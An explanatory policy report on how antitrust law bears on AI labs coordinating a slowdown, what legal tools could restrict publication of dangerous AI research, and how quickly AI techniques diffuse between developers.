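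The Court didn't decide whether this was true. It held that only an agreement's effect on competition matters under the rule of reason, and that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, for safety as well as for price. Because almost any product can hurt people if badly made, an exception for dangerous goods would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

AI companies that agreed not to race because racing is dangerous would make nearly the same argument. Nothing in the 1978 opinion exempts larger harms, though the companies could object that losing control of AI, unlike a bridge collapse, might bring down the rest of the economy.

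Companies would do better to argue that their agreement helps competition. Customers can't easily tell a secure model from an insecure one, so a common test might let companies compete on security. This argument is harder to apply to a cap on how fast everybody's models improve.

### The lawsuit of September 2026

On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei published his first essay on pacing, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all other paying subscribers in the country. They argue that a subscription is worth less if the models improve more slowly than they would under competition. They want triple damages and an order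 to end the alleged agreement.

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* relies on public statements and press reports rather than leaked emails, and treats Amodei's essay as an offer that the other companies accepted. Amodei wrote that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for one. The next day, Chris Lehane, who runs policy at OpenAI, confirmed that the company's joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier. The plaintiffs say the request for a waiver proves that the companies knew the legal risk, and that going ahead without one proves intent. They don't claim that the safety fears are fake, and the 1978 ruling doesn't require them to.

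The case may depend on whether the companies actually agreed to anything. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected a complaint that mainly alleged that telephone companies had behaved alike. Praising an idea online doesn't commit a company to a date or a limit. OpenAI had also taken its position before Amodei's essay appeared. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated* (2026) describes a post from days earlier in which OpenAI supported working with other labs, with or without the government.

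An older case, *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), helps the plaintiffs. Film distributors each received the same proposal from a cinema chain, knew that their rivals had received it too, and acted on it. The Court found a conspiracy without direct evidence that the distributors had agreed. A public invitation followed by matching conduct might therefore be enough to show a conspiracy.

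The subscribers also have to prove a loss, which means showing how good the models would have been without the alleged agreement. Altman said that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be", but this doesn't show how much the difference was worth. If 20 million subscribers each lost even $1 a month for a year, the damages would be $240 million, which would be tripled to $720 million, and the plaintiffs could collect the whole sum from any one of the companies.

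The companies had not commented by the day after the filing, and no ruling appears to have followed by early December.

### What the White House Accord commits companies to

Eleven days after the lawsuit began, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The text, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes at length, carries the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It states that every company is responsible for developing "its own technology" safely, and asks each one for four layers of control:

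- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes the same check
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

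The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices. According to the text, "it may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time, but the companies will take them regardless.

The accord isn't legally binding. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. A company that skipped a promised audit wouldn't violate a regulation, but it might face a claim for deceiving its customers if it had advertised its compliance.

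Those involved disagree on whether the accord is enough. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

The accord carries little antitrust risk as written, because each company controls its own models and none promises to delay anything. The regular meetings are riskier, since a discussion of safety standards can easily turn to release dates. The president's signature wouldn't protect the companies if that happened. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to raise prices. The Supreme Court answered that even tacit approval by officials gave them no immunity.

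### Which forms of cooperation are risky?

| Conduct | Likely danger under American law | What would increase it |
|---|---|---|
| A company delays its own model | Very low | Offering to slow down if rivals do the same |
| Companies share safety findings | Low | Adding release dates, prices or training plans |
| Companies set joint safety standards | Moderate | Writing the standard to shut out a competitor |
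| Companies agree on release dates or limits on progress | High | Punishing companies that go faster |

A company may slow down alone, announce it and hope that others follow. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research is an example. A company may also watch its rivals and stay slow only while they do, which is how restraint survives in Fudenberg and Koh's model. American law doesn't forbid either approach when the companies have no agreement. But a public offer to rivals can be illegal even if nobody accepts it. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper inserts, after its chief executive used a call with investors to propose ending a price war.

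Cybersecurity offers a precedent for sharing safety findings. In 2014, the FTC and the Justice Department stated that companies could generally exchange technical information about cyber threats without violating antitrust law, because it differs from information about prices or business plans. The same reasoning should cover a new jailbreak or a method for detecting deception, but not the size of the next training run. Outside evaluators who work at several companies would need strict rules to keep them from passing one company's plans to another.

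Joint standards are lawful if companies set them fairly, but companies can be tempted to abuse them. In 1980, American makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential fire safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against allowing plastic conduit, and won by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court let a verdict for a plastic conduit maker stand. Frontier developers could similarly write a test that suits their own models and that a smaller competitor can't afford to run.

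### Legal routes to a joint slowdown

A government mandate is the safest route because it requires every developer to slow down, so the companies don't need an agreement. Companies may lobby together for such a law, since the Supreme Court has long protected joint petitions to the government. The plaintiffs in *Buist* say they don't object to such lobbying.

Congress could instead exempt certain agreements from antitrust law. A 2006 law on pandemics and biological threats is a close model. It let the health department bring together companies developing vaccines and drugs, and it exempted agreements from antitrust liability if the attorney general approved them. An AI version could cover only specified safety measures and have an expiration date. But it wouldn't protect companies from the European Commission, which would still apply Article 101.

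An exemption looks unlikely for now. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad one. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for companies this powerful. Most of the antitrust specialists who answered a question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

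Companies can sometimes get antitrust guidance quickly. A company can describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to sue. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. During the Covid-19 pandemic, both agencies promised to answer urgent health requests within seven days. But a letter doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing, so customers could have brought the *Buist* lawsuit even if the department had approved the companies' talks. One of the Chamber's experts also doubts that, after *Professional Engineers*, the agencies may weigh lost competition against safety at all.

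The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers more protection, though for a narrower purpose. It requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and a venture that notifies the government in time owes only actual damages, rather than triple, if it loses an antitrust suit. The act could protect frontier developers that jointly fund a laboratory for alignment research, but not an agreement to slow one another down, because it generally excludes agreements that restrict the members' other research.

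Voluntary agreements under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act come closest to suiting a joint slowdown. The president can invite companies to cooperate for national defence, and companies that follow an approved agreement gain a defence against antitrust lawsuits. The attorney general must find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. In 2020, the government used this power to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Such an agreement could conceivably limit the pace of AI research under official supervision, without a new law. But a developer could refuse to join, and the president would first have to accept that the pace of AI threatens national defence. Trump has described efforts to limit the technology as part of a conspiracy.

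### Do the companies need special permission?

Amodei wants the government to mediate "or at least enable" talks between frontier companies. Altman welcomes federal safety requirements, but says OpenAI can start work without waiting for legislation or an exemption. Miller agrees in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

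Amodei and Altman may both be right, because they are partly talking about different things. Companies can already let in outside evaluators and share safety findings. Amodei also wants common limits on progress, which are much harder to defend without a mandate or an exemption.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, though they too want a way to hold safety talks until the federal government provides leadership. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests are compatible, since a company may want permission to coordinate while it waits for a law, but an exemption would benefit the companies even if no law passed.

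Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects that the rules can't come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). Cohere competes with those companies and might have to follow limits it had no part in setting. On enforcement, Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires the banks to admit them, whereas an AI company that invites evaluators can also send them away.

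A waiver that covered only conversations, with officials present and a public record, would meet part of Gomez's objection. It wouldn't be enough for a cap on progress, because a cap also affects customers and smaller developers who took no part in the talks. They would have a better chance to object if a public agency proposed the cap, took comments and defended it in court.

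## Can the law stop AI research from being published?

A developer that slows its own research can still speed up other developers' research by publishing a method or releasing a model's weights. American law offers several ways to keep technical information secret, but lawmakers designed nearly all of them for other technologies. They work fairly well for weights that a company already guards, but poorly for a paper that a researcher wants to publish.

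### Statutes, funding and contracts

The Atomic Energy Act is the strictest secrecy law, but it covers a narrow subject. It restricts all data about designing, making or using nuclear weapons, producing plutonium or enriched uranium, or using those materials for energy. Such information is secret from the moment it is created, so the government has to show only that it fits the definition and that the publisher had the knowledge the act requires, as Goodale explained in *'Born Classified'* (1979). The act would cover an AI paper that explained how to design a warhead, but not one on cheaper ways to train language models, however dangerous the models.

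The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers every technology, but only when someone applies for a patent. If a defence agency thinks publishing the application would harm national security, the Commissioner of Patents can order the inventor to keep the invention secret. PolicyRisk's *Title 35, §181*, a guide to the statute, explains that an order lasts up to a year and that the Commissioner can keep renewing it. But AI researchers often publish without applying for a patent. Technical papers and software outside patent applications fall under export law instead, according to *Administration of the Invention Secrecy Act in the Patent and Trademark Office* (1991).

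The government can classify research that it owns, controls or pays someone to produce for it. That easily covers a model that a defence contractor builds to order, including its weights. An ordinary university grant usually doesn't give the government that much control, so an agency that wants a say over publication has to write that right into the agreement before the work starts.

Private agreements probably keep more AI research secret than any of these laws. Employees who sign a confidentiality agreement can't publish their company's training methods, and trade secret law lets the company sue if they take its code or weights to a competitor. But trade secret law doesn't stop the company itself from publishing, or a rival from publishing the same method after discovering it independently.

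| Legal tool | AI paper | Source code | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | Only if it reveals nuclear information | Only if it reveals nuclear information | Unclear, even if the model can supply such information |
| Patent secrecy order | Only what also appears in a patent application | Only what also appears in a patent application | Almost never, since developers don't patent weights |
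| Classification | Work for the government or under its control | Work for the government or under its control | Work for the government or under its control |
| Contract and trade secret law | Binds authors who agreed to secrecy | Binds employees; allows suits over theft | Binds employees; allows suits over theft |
| Export controls | Doesn't apply if the author means to publish | Same, except for some encryption code | Can apply while the weights are secret |

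### Export controls and the exception for open research

US export controls cover information as well as goods. Under the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers, showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. If the rules had no exceptions, a professor might need a licence to discuss a result with a doctoral student from China.

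The first of two large exceptions covers published information, which needs no licence unless it is encryption code, according to the bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. Under the same exception, researchers can send manuscripts and algorithms to foreign co-authors, reviewers and conference organisers before publication if they intend to make the work public, according to the text of the regulation on CustomsMobile, a customs reference site.

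The second exception covers fundamental research. The bureau's rule on *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines this as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have not accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. Florida International University's *Controlled Information & Fundamental Research* warns the university's staff that a project becomes subject to export controls if they accept limits on publication or on foreign participants.

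Because of these exceptions, the regulations apply to a team that keeps a dangerous method secret but not to one that posts it online. The cautious team might need a licence to share the work with its own foreign members, depending on the method and where they come from. Researchers can avoid this by voluntarily letting the government review a paper, since they keep the exception if they follow the outcome of the review.

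In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added the weights of the most advanced models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, to the export control list. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains. The rule therefore protected weights that developers were already keeping secret, but didn't forbid anyone to publish weights.

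Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the department had taken none of the formal steps to rescind it. The rule was still legally in effect, though commentators often describe it as repealed, so officials could presumably have started enforcing it again without writing a new one.

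The department can also act without a general rule. It can send a single company an "is informed" letter, which requires the company to have a licence effective immediately (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Officials had mostly used these letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The directive that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market in June 2026 was one of these letters.

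The letter's legal basis was weak because it covered the use of a model and not just its weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the bureau published three opinions between 2009 and 2014 under which using software remotely wasn't an export. The letter also relied partly on a regulation about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, yet it applied to foreigners everywhere. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or code. The department might reply that a rival with enough answers can copy some of the model's ability through distillation. A customer with employees in Canada sued, but the department withdrew the controls a week later, so the court may never decide whether they were legal. The government could much more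 easily justify controls on secret weights, since whoever receives them has the technology itself.

### The magazine and the hydrogen bomb

If export law doesn't cover a publication, the government can ask a court to forbid it. An order that stops speech before publication is a prior restraint, and American courts presume that such orders violate the First Amendment's protection of speech and the press. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court allowed a narrow exception for national security, under which the government could, for example, stop a newspaper from revealing when troopships will sail in wartime.

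In 1971, the US Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions about Vietnam. Two justices wrote that the government had to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

The government met that test eight years later, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had worked out how a hydrogen bomb operates, and *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print his article. Judge Warren forbade the magazine to publish the technical parts. He concluded that the article contained concepts that were vital to the bomb and that he couldn't find in public sources.

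Warren accepted that Morland's article wouldn't enable anyone to build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but he worried that it could help a medium-sized country get one sooner. The magazine argued that other countries would get the bomb eventually anyway, and Warren replied that time itself can be very important. He also reasoned that a mistake in stopping the article could be corrected later, whereas wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war.

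This reasoning would help a government that wanted to delay a dangerous AI method, but the decision is a weak precedent because it came from a single trial judge, whose rulings don't bind other courts. While the case was on appeal, another newspaper published much of the same information and the government dropped the case. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, notes that the Supreme Court therefore lost its chance to rule on whether information can be born secret.

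Warren also stressed that a specific act of Congress applied to the article, which hadn't been true of the Pentagon Papers. He added that he would have issued the order even without the act. A government trying to suppress an AI paper would have to rely on that remark.

### Is software speech?

In the 1990s, export rules treated encryption software much as they treated weapons. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department for permission to publish it. The department refused permission for the source code and, at first, for a paper describing the method.

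Bernstein sued and won. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), Judge Fletcher wrote for a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court that the rules were a prepublication licensing scheme that burdened scientific expression, gave officials unlimited discretion, and lacked adequate safeguards for applicants. The panel thought source code was speech because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to one another, as mathematicians use equations. Judge Nelson dissented, objecting that the basic function of encryption code is to control a computer.

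Less than five months after the panel issued its opinion, the full court decided to rehear the case, and Chief Judge Hug's order in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) withdrew the opinion. The dispute ended before the full court ruled, so the panel's opinion has no legal force, though other courts have adopted much of its reasoning.

The government can sometimes restrict code even when it counts as speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment applied to a program for unlocking DVDs, but upheld an order against distributing it. The court reasoned that the order targeted what the program did and only incidentally affected what it expressed. A government lawyer would cite *Corley* against anyone who wanted to publish code for training a dangerous model.

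### Mark and Scher's argument

Mark and Scher use these cases to predict how courts would treat AI. Training algorithms, which people write, read, teach and discuss, are probably protected speech for the same reason as Snuffle, though a court might give less protection to a company's commercial code than to an academic's.

Weights are different because they are instructions to a machine, and people don't use them to explain ideas to each other. Mark and Scher compare them to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, reaches the same conclusion and points out that even a skilled engineer can't understand a model by reading its billions of weights.

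Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the text that a model generates as the speech of the person using it, much as the law protects a person who spends money to spread a message. Restricting a model's release could therefore affect speech even if the weights themselves aren't speech.

Mark and Scher conclude that classifying AI research is harder to defend than licensing the release of models. Classification would forbid researchers to communicate ideas, the kind of restraint the Supreme Court rejected in the Pentagon Papers case. To justify it, the government would need hard evidence of direct and immediate damage. It had such evidence about nuclear weapons, but when they wrote in 2025, nobody had seen AI cause comparable destruction.

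A licensing rule still allows for permission, and courts can accept one if it has the safeguards that the encryption rules lacked. If its safety tests measure what a model does, regardless of the views it expresses, the government only has to show that they serve an important interest. A rule that tests for particular content, such as instructions for making a pathogen, must meet a stricter standard by serving a compelling interest and restricting little more speech than necessary.

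Mark and Scher think the law could stop AI research from being published. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid a charity from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups. The government didn't have to prove that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher expect this precedent to help more when the risk is biological weapons than when it is loss of control, which a judge might find too abstract.

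Parts of the argument are less certain than they sound. Mark and Scher say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code, but Rozenshtein reads the opinion as expressly leaving that question open. Mark and Scher also treat the "direct, immediate, and irreparable" test as the Supreme Court's own, but it came from two of the nine justices, so a future court could choose a different test for an AI paper.

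The claim that weights aren't speech has exceptions too. Rozenshtein compares models to video games, which the government can't ban from sale even though their object code isn't speech. Someone might also publish weights to protest AI regulation. EFF, the digital rights group that represented Bernstein, goes further and argues that restricting access to AI models raises the same constitutional problems as restricting encryption did.

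Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, looks at training instead. Anthropic's staff write a constitution of values and use it to train Claude. The Supreme Court has treated custom wedding websites as pure speech even though a business sold them, so a developer might argue by analogy that its model carries the company's own message. This argument would work better against a rule about how Claude must behave than against a rule about who may download it.

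### A university team finds a cheaper method

Suppose a team at an American university discovers a training method that cuts the compute needed to train a model that can hack at an expert level by a factor of 20, so a training run that would have cost $100 million now costs $5 million. An ordinary federal grant paid for the work, one of the authors is a foreign national, and the team plans to post the paper and code on Friday.

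The Atomic Energy Act doesn't apply because the method has nothing to do with nuclear weapons. The government could impose a patent secrecy order only if the university has filed a patent application and an agency notices it by Friday. The grant has no clause that lets the government review publications, so the funding agency can ask the team to delay publication but can't order it to.

The Commerce Department could send a letter within hours. S&P Global (2026) reports that a senior official told Congress the Anthropic letter had needed no review by other agencies. But the regulation behind that letter covers only items subject to the export rules, and those rules don't apply to research that a team intends to publish. The letter could work against a trained model that the team meant to keep private. Economic sanctions wouldn't stop publication either, because the main sanctions law exempts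 "informational materials".

The remaining option is a court order. In the *Progressive* case, the government filed its complaint on March 8 and got a temporary order the next day and an injunction on March 26. But the magazine had sent its article to the Department of Energy on February 27 and waited while officials read it. A team that simply posts its paper gives the government no such warning.

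If the case did reach a judge, the team could argue that Congress has passed no law against publishing AI methods. It could also argue that the harm is indirect, since someone else would have to train the model and attack a network with it, and that the same method would make defensive tools cheaper. The government would answer that Warren stopped an article that would only have helped other countries build a hydrogen bomb faster, and that a criminal group can rent chips far more easily than a country can build such a bomb. The team would probably win unless the government had strong test results showing, for example, that a cheap model trained with the method had broken into well-defended systems.

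The government's most promising option is therefore to ask the team for a voluntary review. The team could publish the general finding and hold back the code while officials warn the owners of vulnerable software. In 1979, the Federation of American Scientists urged a similar settlement in the *Progressive* case, and Warren offered the two sides a panel of mediators.

Congress could make such reviews compulsory. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that high-risk organisations and researchers submit their results to an authority before publication. That would give officials the warning they lack, but it would also be a prepublication licensing scheme for science, the kind of scheme the *Bernstein* panel struck down. It would have a better chance in court if it covered only a short list of dangerous results and required the authority to answer within days.

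### The European Union and China

European law also leaves most open research unrestricted. The EU's export controls exempt basic scientific research and information in the public domain. Member states keep their own powers over classified information. European human rights law allows prior restraints more readily than the First Amendment does, though a government still has to convince a court that the restriction is necessary.

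A Dutch case shows how uncertain the research exemption can be. In 2012, the Netherlands required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before sending a paper on bird flu to an American journal. A court upheld the requirement in 2013. An appeals court set that judgment aside in 2015 without deciding whether he had needed a licence, so a European AI team couldn't be sure that its academic work is exempt.

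China's government has much broader powers. Its state secrets law covers science and technology, and its list of restricted technology exports has included some AI methods since 2020. Inventors need a security review before applying abroad for a patent on something they developed in China. The constitution provides for freedom of speech and scientific research, but courts can't overturn a law for violating it. The university team would therefore have almost no way to resist an order to stay silent. Even so, the government let DeepSeek publish the weights of V3 and a detailed account of how it trained the model.

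## How long can a dangerous technique be kept from spreading?

A law against publication can delay the spread of a technique but can't prevent it, because other developers may steal the technique, hire someone who knows it or work it out themselves. The length of the delay depends largely on how many of them are already close to working it out. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic announced the same mathematical discovery a day apart.

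### How techniques spread

Diffusion is the spread of a technique, model or capability from its first developer to others. It happens through several channels, and what recipients get depends on the channel.

| Channel | What others gain | What can slow it |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | An idea, often with enough detail to repeat the work | Delaying publication, or leaving out code |
| Open weights | A finished model | Not releasing the weights; nothing works afterwards |
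| Staff moves | Know-how, including which experiments failed | Confidentiality agreements; dividing secrets among teams |
| Theft | Weights, code or research notes | Computer security; giving fewer people access |
| Distillation (training one model on another's outputs) | Some of the skills that show in the model's answers | Choosing customers carefully; blocking suspicious bulk use |
| Independent discovery | The same result, through their own work | Only limits on the research itself |

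Someone who reads a paper still needs engineers and chips to use the idea, but someone who downloads a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it. A paying customer can also distill a model by collecting its answers and training another model on them. This requires no leak, but it doesn't reveal how the developer trained the original. Even perfect security wouldn't prevent others from discovering a technique independently.

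### When does publication help defenders?

Publishing a dangerous finding can also help people protect themselves against it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains when publication helps defenders more than attackers.

Publishing a dangerous technique helps attackers who can use it but would not have obtained it otherwise. These are mostly people skilled enough to apply the technique but not to discover it. Who benefits also depends on what the developer publishes. A description of the idea mainly helps strong research groups, code helps less skilled people, and model weights help those who can't afford to train a model.

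Defenders gain if the finding is new to them, enough people will work on a remedy, an effective remedy is possible, and it reaches the people at risk at a reasonable cost.

Software flaws often meet these conditions. A programmer can usually write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway. Security researchers therefore tend to warn the software's maker first and publish later.

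Biological findings can be much harder to defend against. Some viruses are hard to vaccinate against, and there is still no vaccine for HIV. Even a good vaccine has to be given to millions of people, which takes far longer than a software update. Mechanical locks have a similar problem. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete fix was to replace the whole lock system.

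Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. AI misuse often exploits social habits that a software update can't fix. For example, criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and people can't easily stop trusting familiar voices. Automatic detection is of limited help because an attacker can train a model to evade the detector. But their framework covers only security, so research that would make misuse worse may still be worth publishing for its other benefits.

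The argument for openness about software flaws has weakened since 2020. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. A published fix shows an attacker where the flaw is, so developers now have a stronger reason to deliver fixes quickly.

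Defenders may also lack the staff to keep up. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical flaw disclosures, called "Black October," that strained the specialists who respond to attacks.

### Patent secrecy in the Second World War

In July 1940, Congress let the US Patent Office keep inventions secret if disclosure might harm national defence. The office issued more than 11,000 secrecy orders during the war, for about one in 25 patent applications. Inventors who broke an order risked up to two years in prison. In November 1945, the office lifted nearly all the remaining orders at once.

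Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this sudden end to measure how secrecy affects later invention. Officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy, so simply comparing secret patents with others would mislead. But secrecy could last five years for an invention from 1940 and only months for one from 1945. Gross therefore compared secret patents with non-secret ones from the same year and technical class, then checked whether the difference changed as the period of secrecy became shorter.

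Secret patents filed in 1945 by companies outside the government's wartime research programme were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940, which stayed secret for longer. Patents from the programme's contractors showed no such difference, perhaps because contractors could get permission to share inventions with military suppliers. The missing citations would mostly have come from patents filed three to four years after the secret one. Longer secrecy therefore seems to have prevented a generation of follow-on inventions without causing people to forget the original ones.

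Secrecy also changed what companies worked on. Companies that received many secrecy orders in a field were more likely to stop patenting there, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small companies and those without government research contracts. Some may have continued the research without patenting it, but Gross thinks they probably did less research, since large companies would have found it easier than small ones to rely on trade secrets.

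The orders seem to have kept inventions out of print. Gross took words that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents and tracked their use in other patents and a large collection of scanned books. Words from secret patents were no more common than other new words before 1945, but their use jumped that year. This test can't detect espionage, because a spy who copied a blueprint wouldn't have published it.

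A similar scheme would miss much AI research, because developers often don't apply for patents. The wartime orders also lasted for years, but AI developers now catch up with one another in months.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The best public measure of diffusion in AI is the time open-weight models take to match closed ones. Raschka (2026) calculated this lag in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* using an index that scores models of different ages on a common scale. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4. By this method, the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model.

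Other measures of general ability give slightly longer lags. Epoch AI found that the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete.

The lag is longer in cybersecurity. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on Epoch AI's index of hacking skills. The leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months for two earlier models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two organisations use different tests, so the October figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

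Public benchmarks may make open-weight models look better than they are, since developers can train on the questions or similar ones. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks but by eight to ten on private ones.

All of these lags start when a closed model is released to the public. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company used a model internally for two months before releasing it, a three-month lag would mean that outsiders got comparable weights five months after the company did.

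It is also unclear from the lags how the followers caught up. If they relied mainly on distillation, closed developers could lengthen the lag by restricting who uses their models. If the followers made the same discoveries themselves, such restrictions would achieve little.

### Two labs, one discovery

For about 25 years, computer scientists relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of a problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. The problem is to decide whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a list of simple logical conditions.

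OpenAI announced on October 26, 2026 that one of its models had refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic posted its own refutation the next day. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. The paper describes the two discoveries as independent and concurrent. If either company had kept its proof secret, the other would have published the result anyway.

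Neither company had an obvious reason for secrecy, because the result has no practical use for an attacker. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

The hypothesis was also a famous open problem, and both companies had strong models and could build on the same published mathematics. A discovery that nobody else is looking for might stay secret much longer.

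A second case involved a real danger. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They also withheld their methods and exact discovery dates, so outsiders can't tell how far apart the discoveries were.

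Shevlane and Dafoe's conditions support temporary secrecy here. The remedy is to switch to newer "post-quantum" standards, which don't share the weaknesses, but replacing the old cryptography takes a long time. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which have brought their own migration forward by years, don't expect to finish until the first half of 2027. Until the old cryptography is replaced, publishing the methods would help attackers more than defenders.

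The companies couldn't urge everyone to replace the old systems without revealing that the weaknesses existed. Other researchers learn from the warning that there is something to find, which may be a valuable clue. Silence also has drawbacks. Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, describes two weeks of rumours in November, including false claims that AI had broken RSA, a widely used encryption method. The four papers Anthropic then published were on a different kind of cryptography and posed no immediate threat.

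### What developers choose to withhold

OpenAI made an early attempt at voluntary restraint with GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and fake product reviews, so it released the smallest version first and the largest only in November. By then, two master's students at Brown University had trained and published their own copy to show that the delay was futile.

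The students could do this because OpenAI had withheld the weights but described the method. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that many groups can rebuild a model from a paper, though very few could have come up with the idea. A staged release of weights therefore protects mainly against people who can't train the model themselves.

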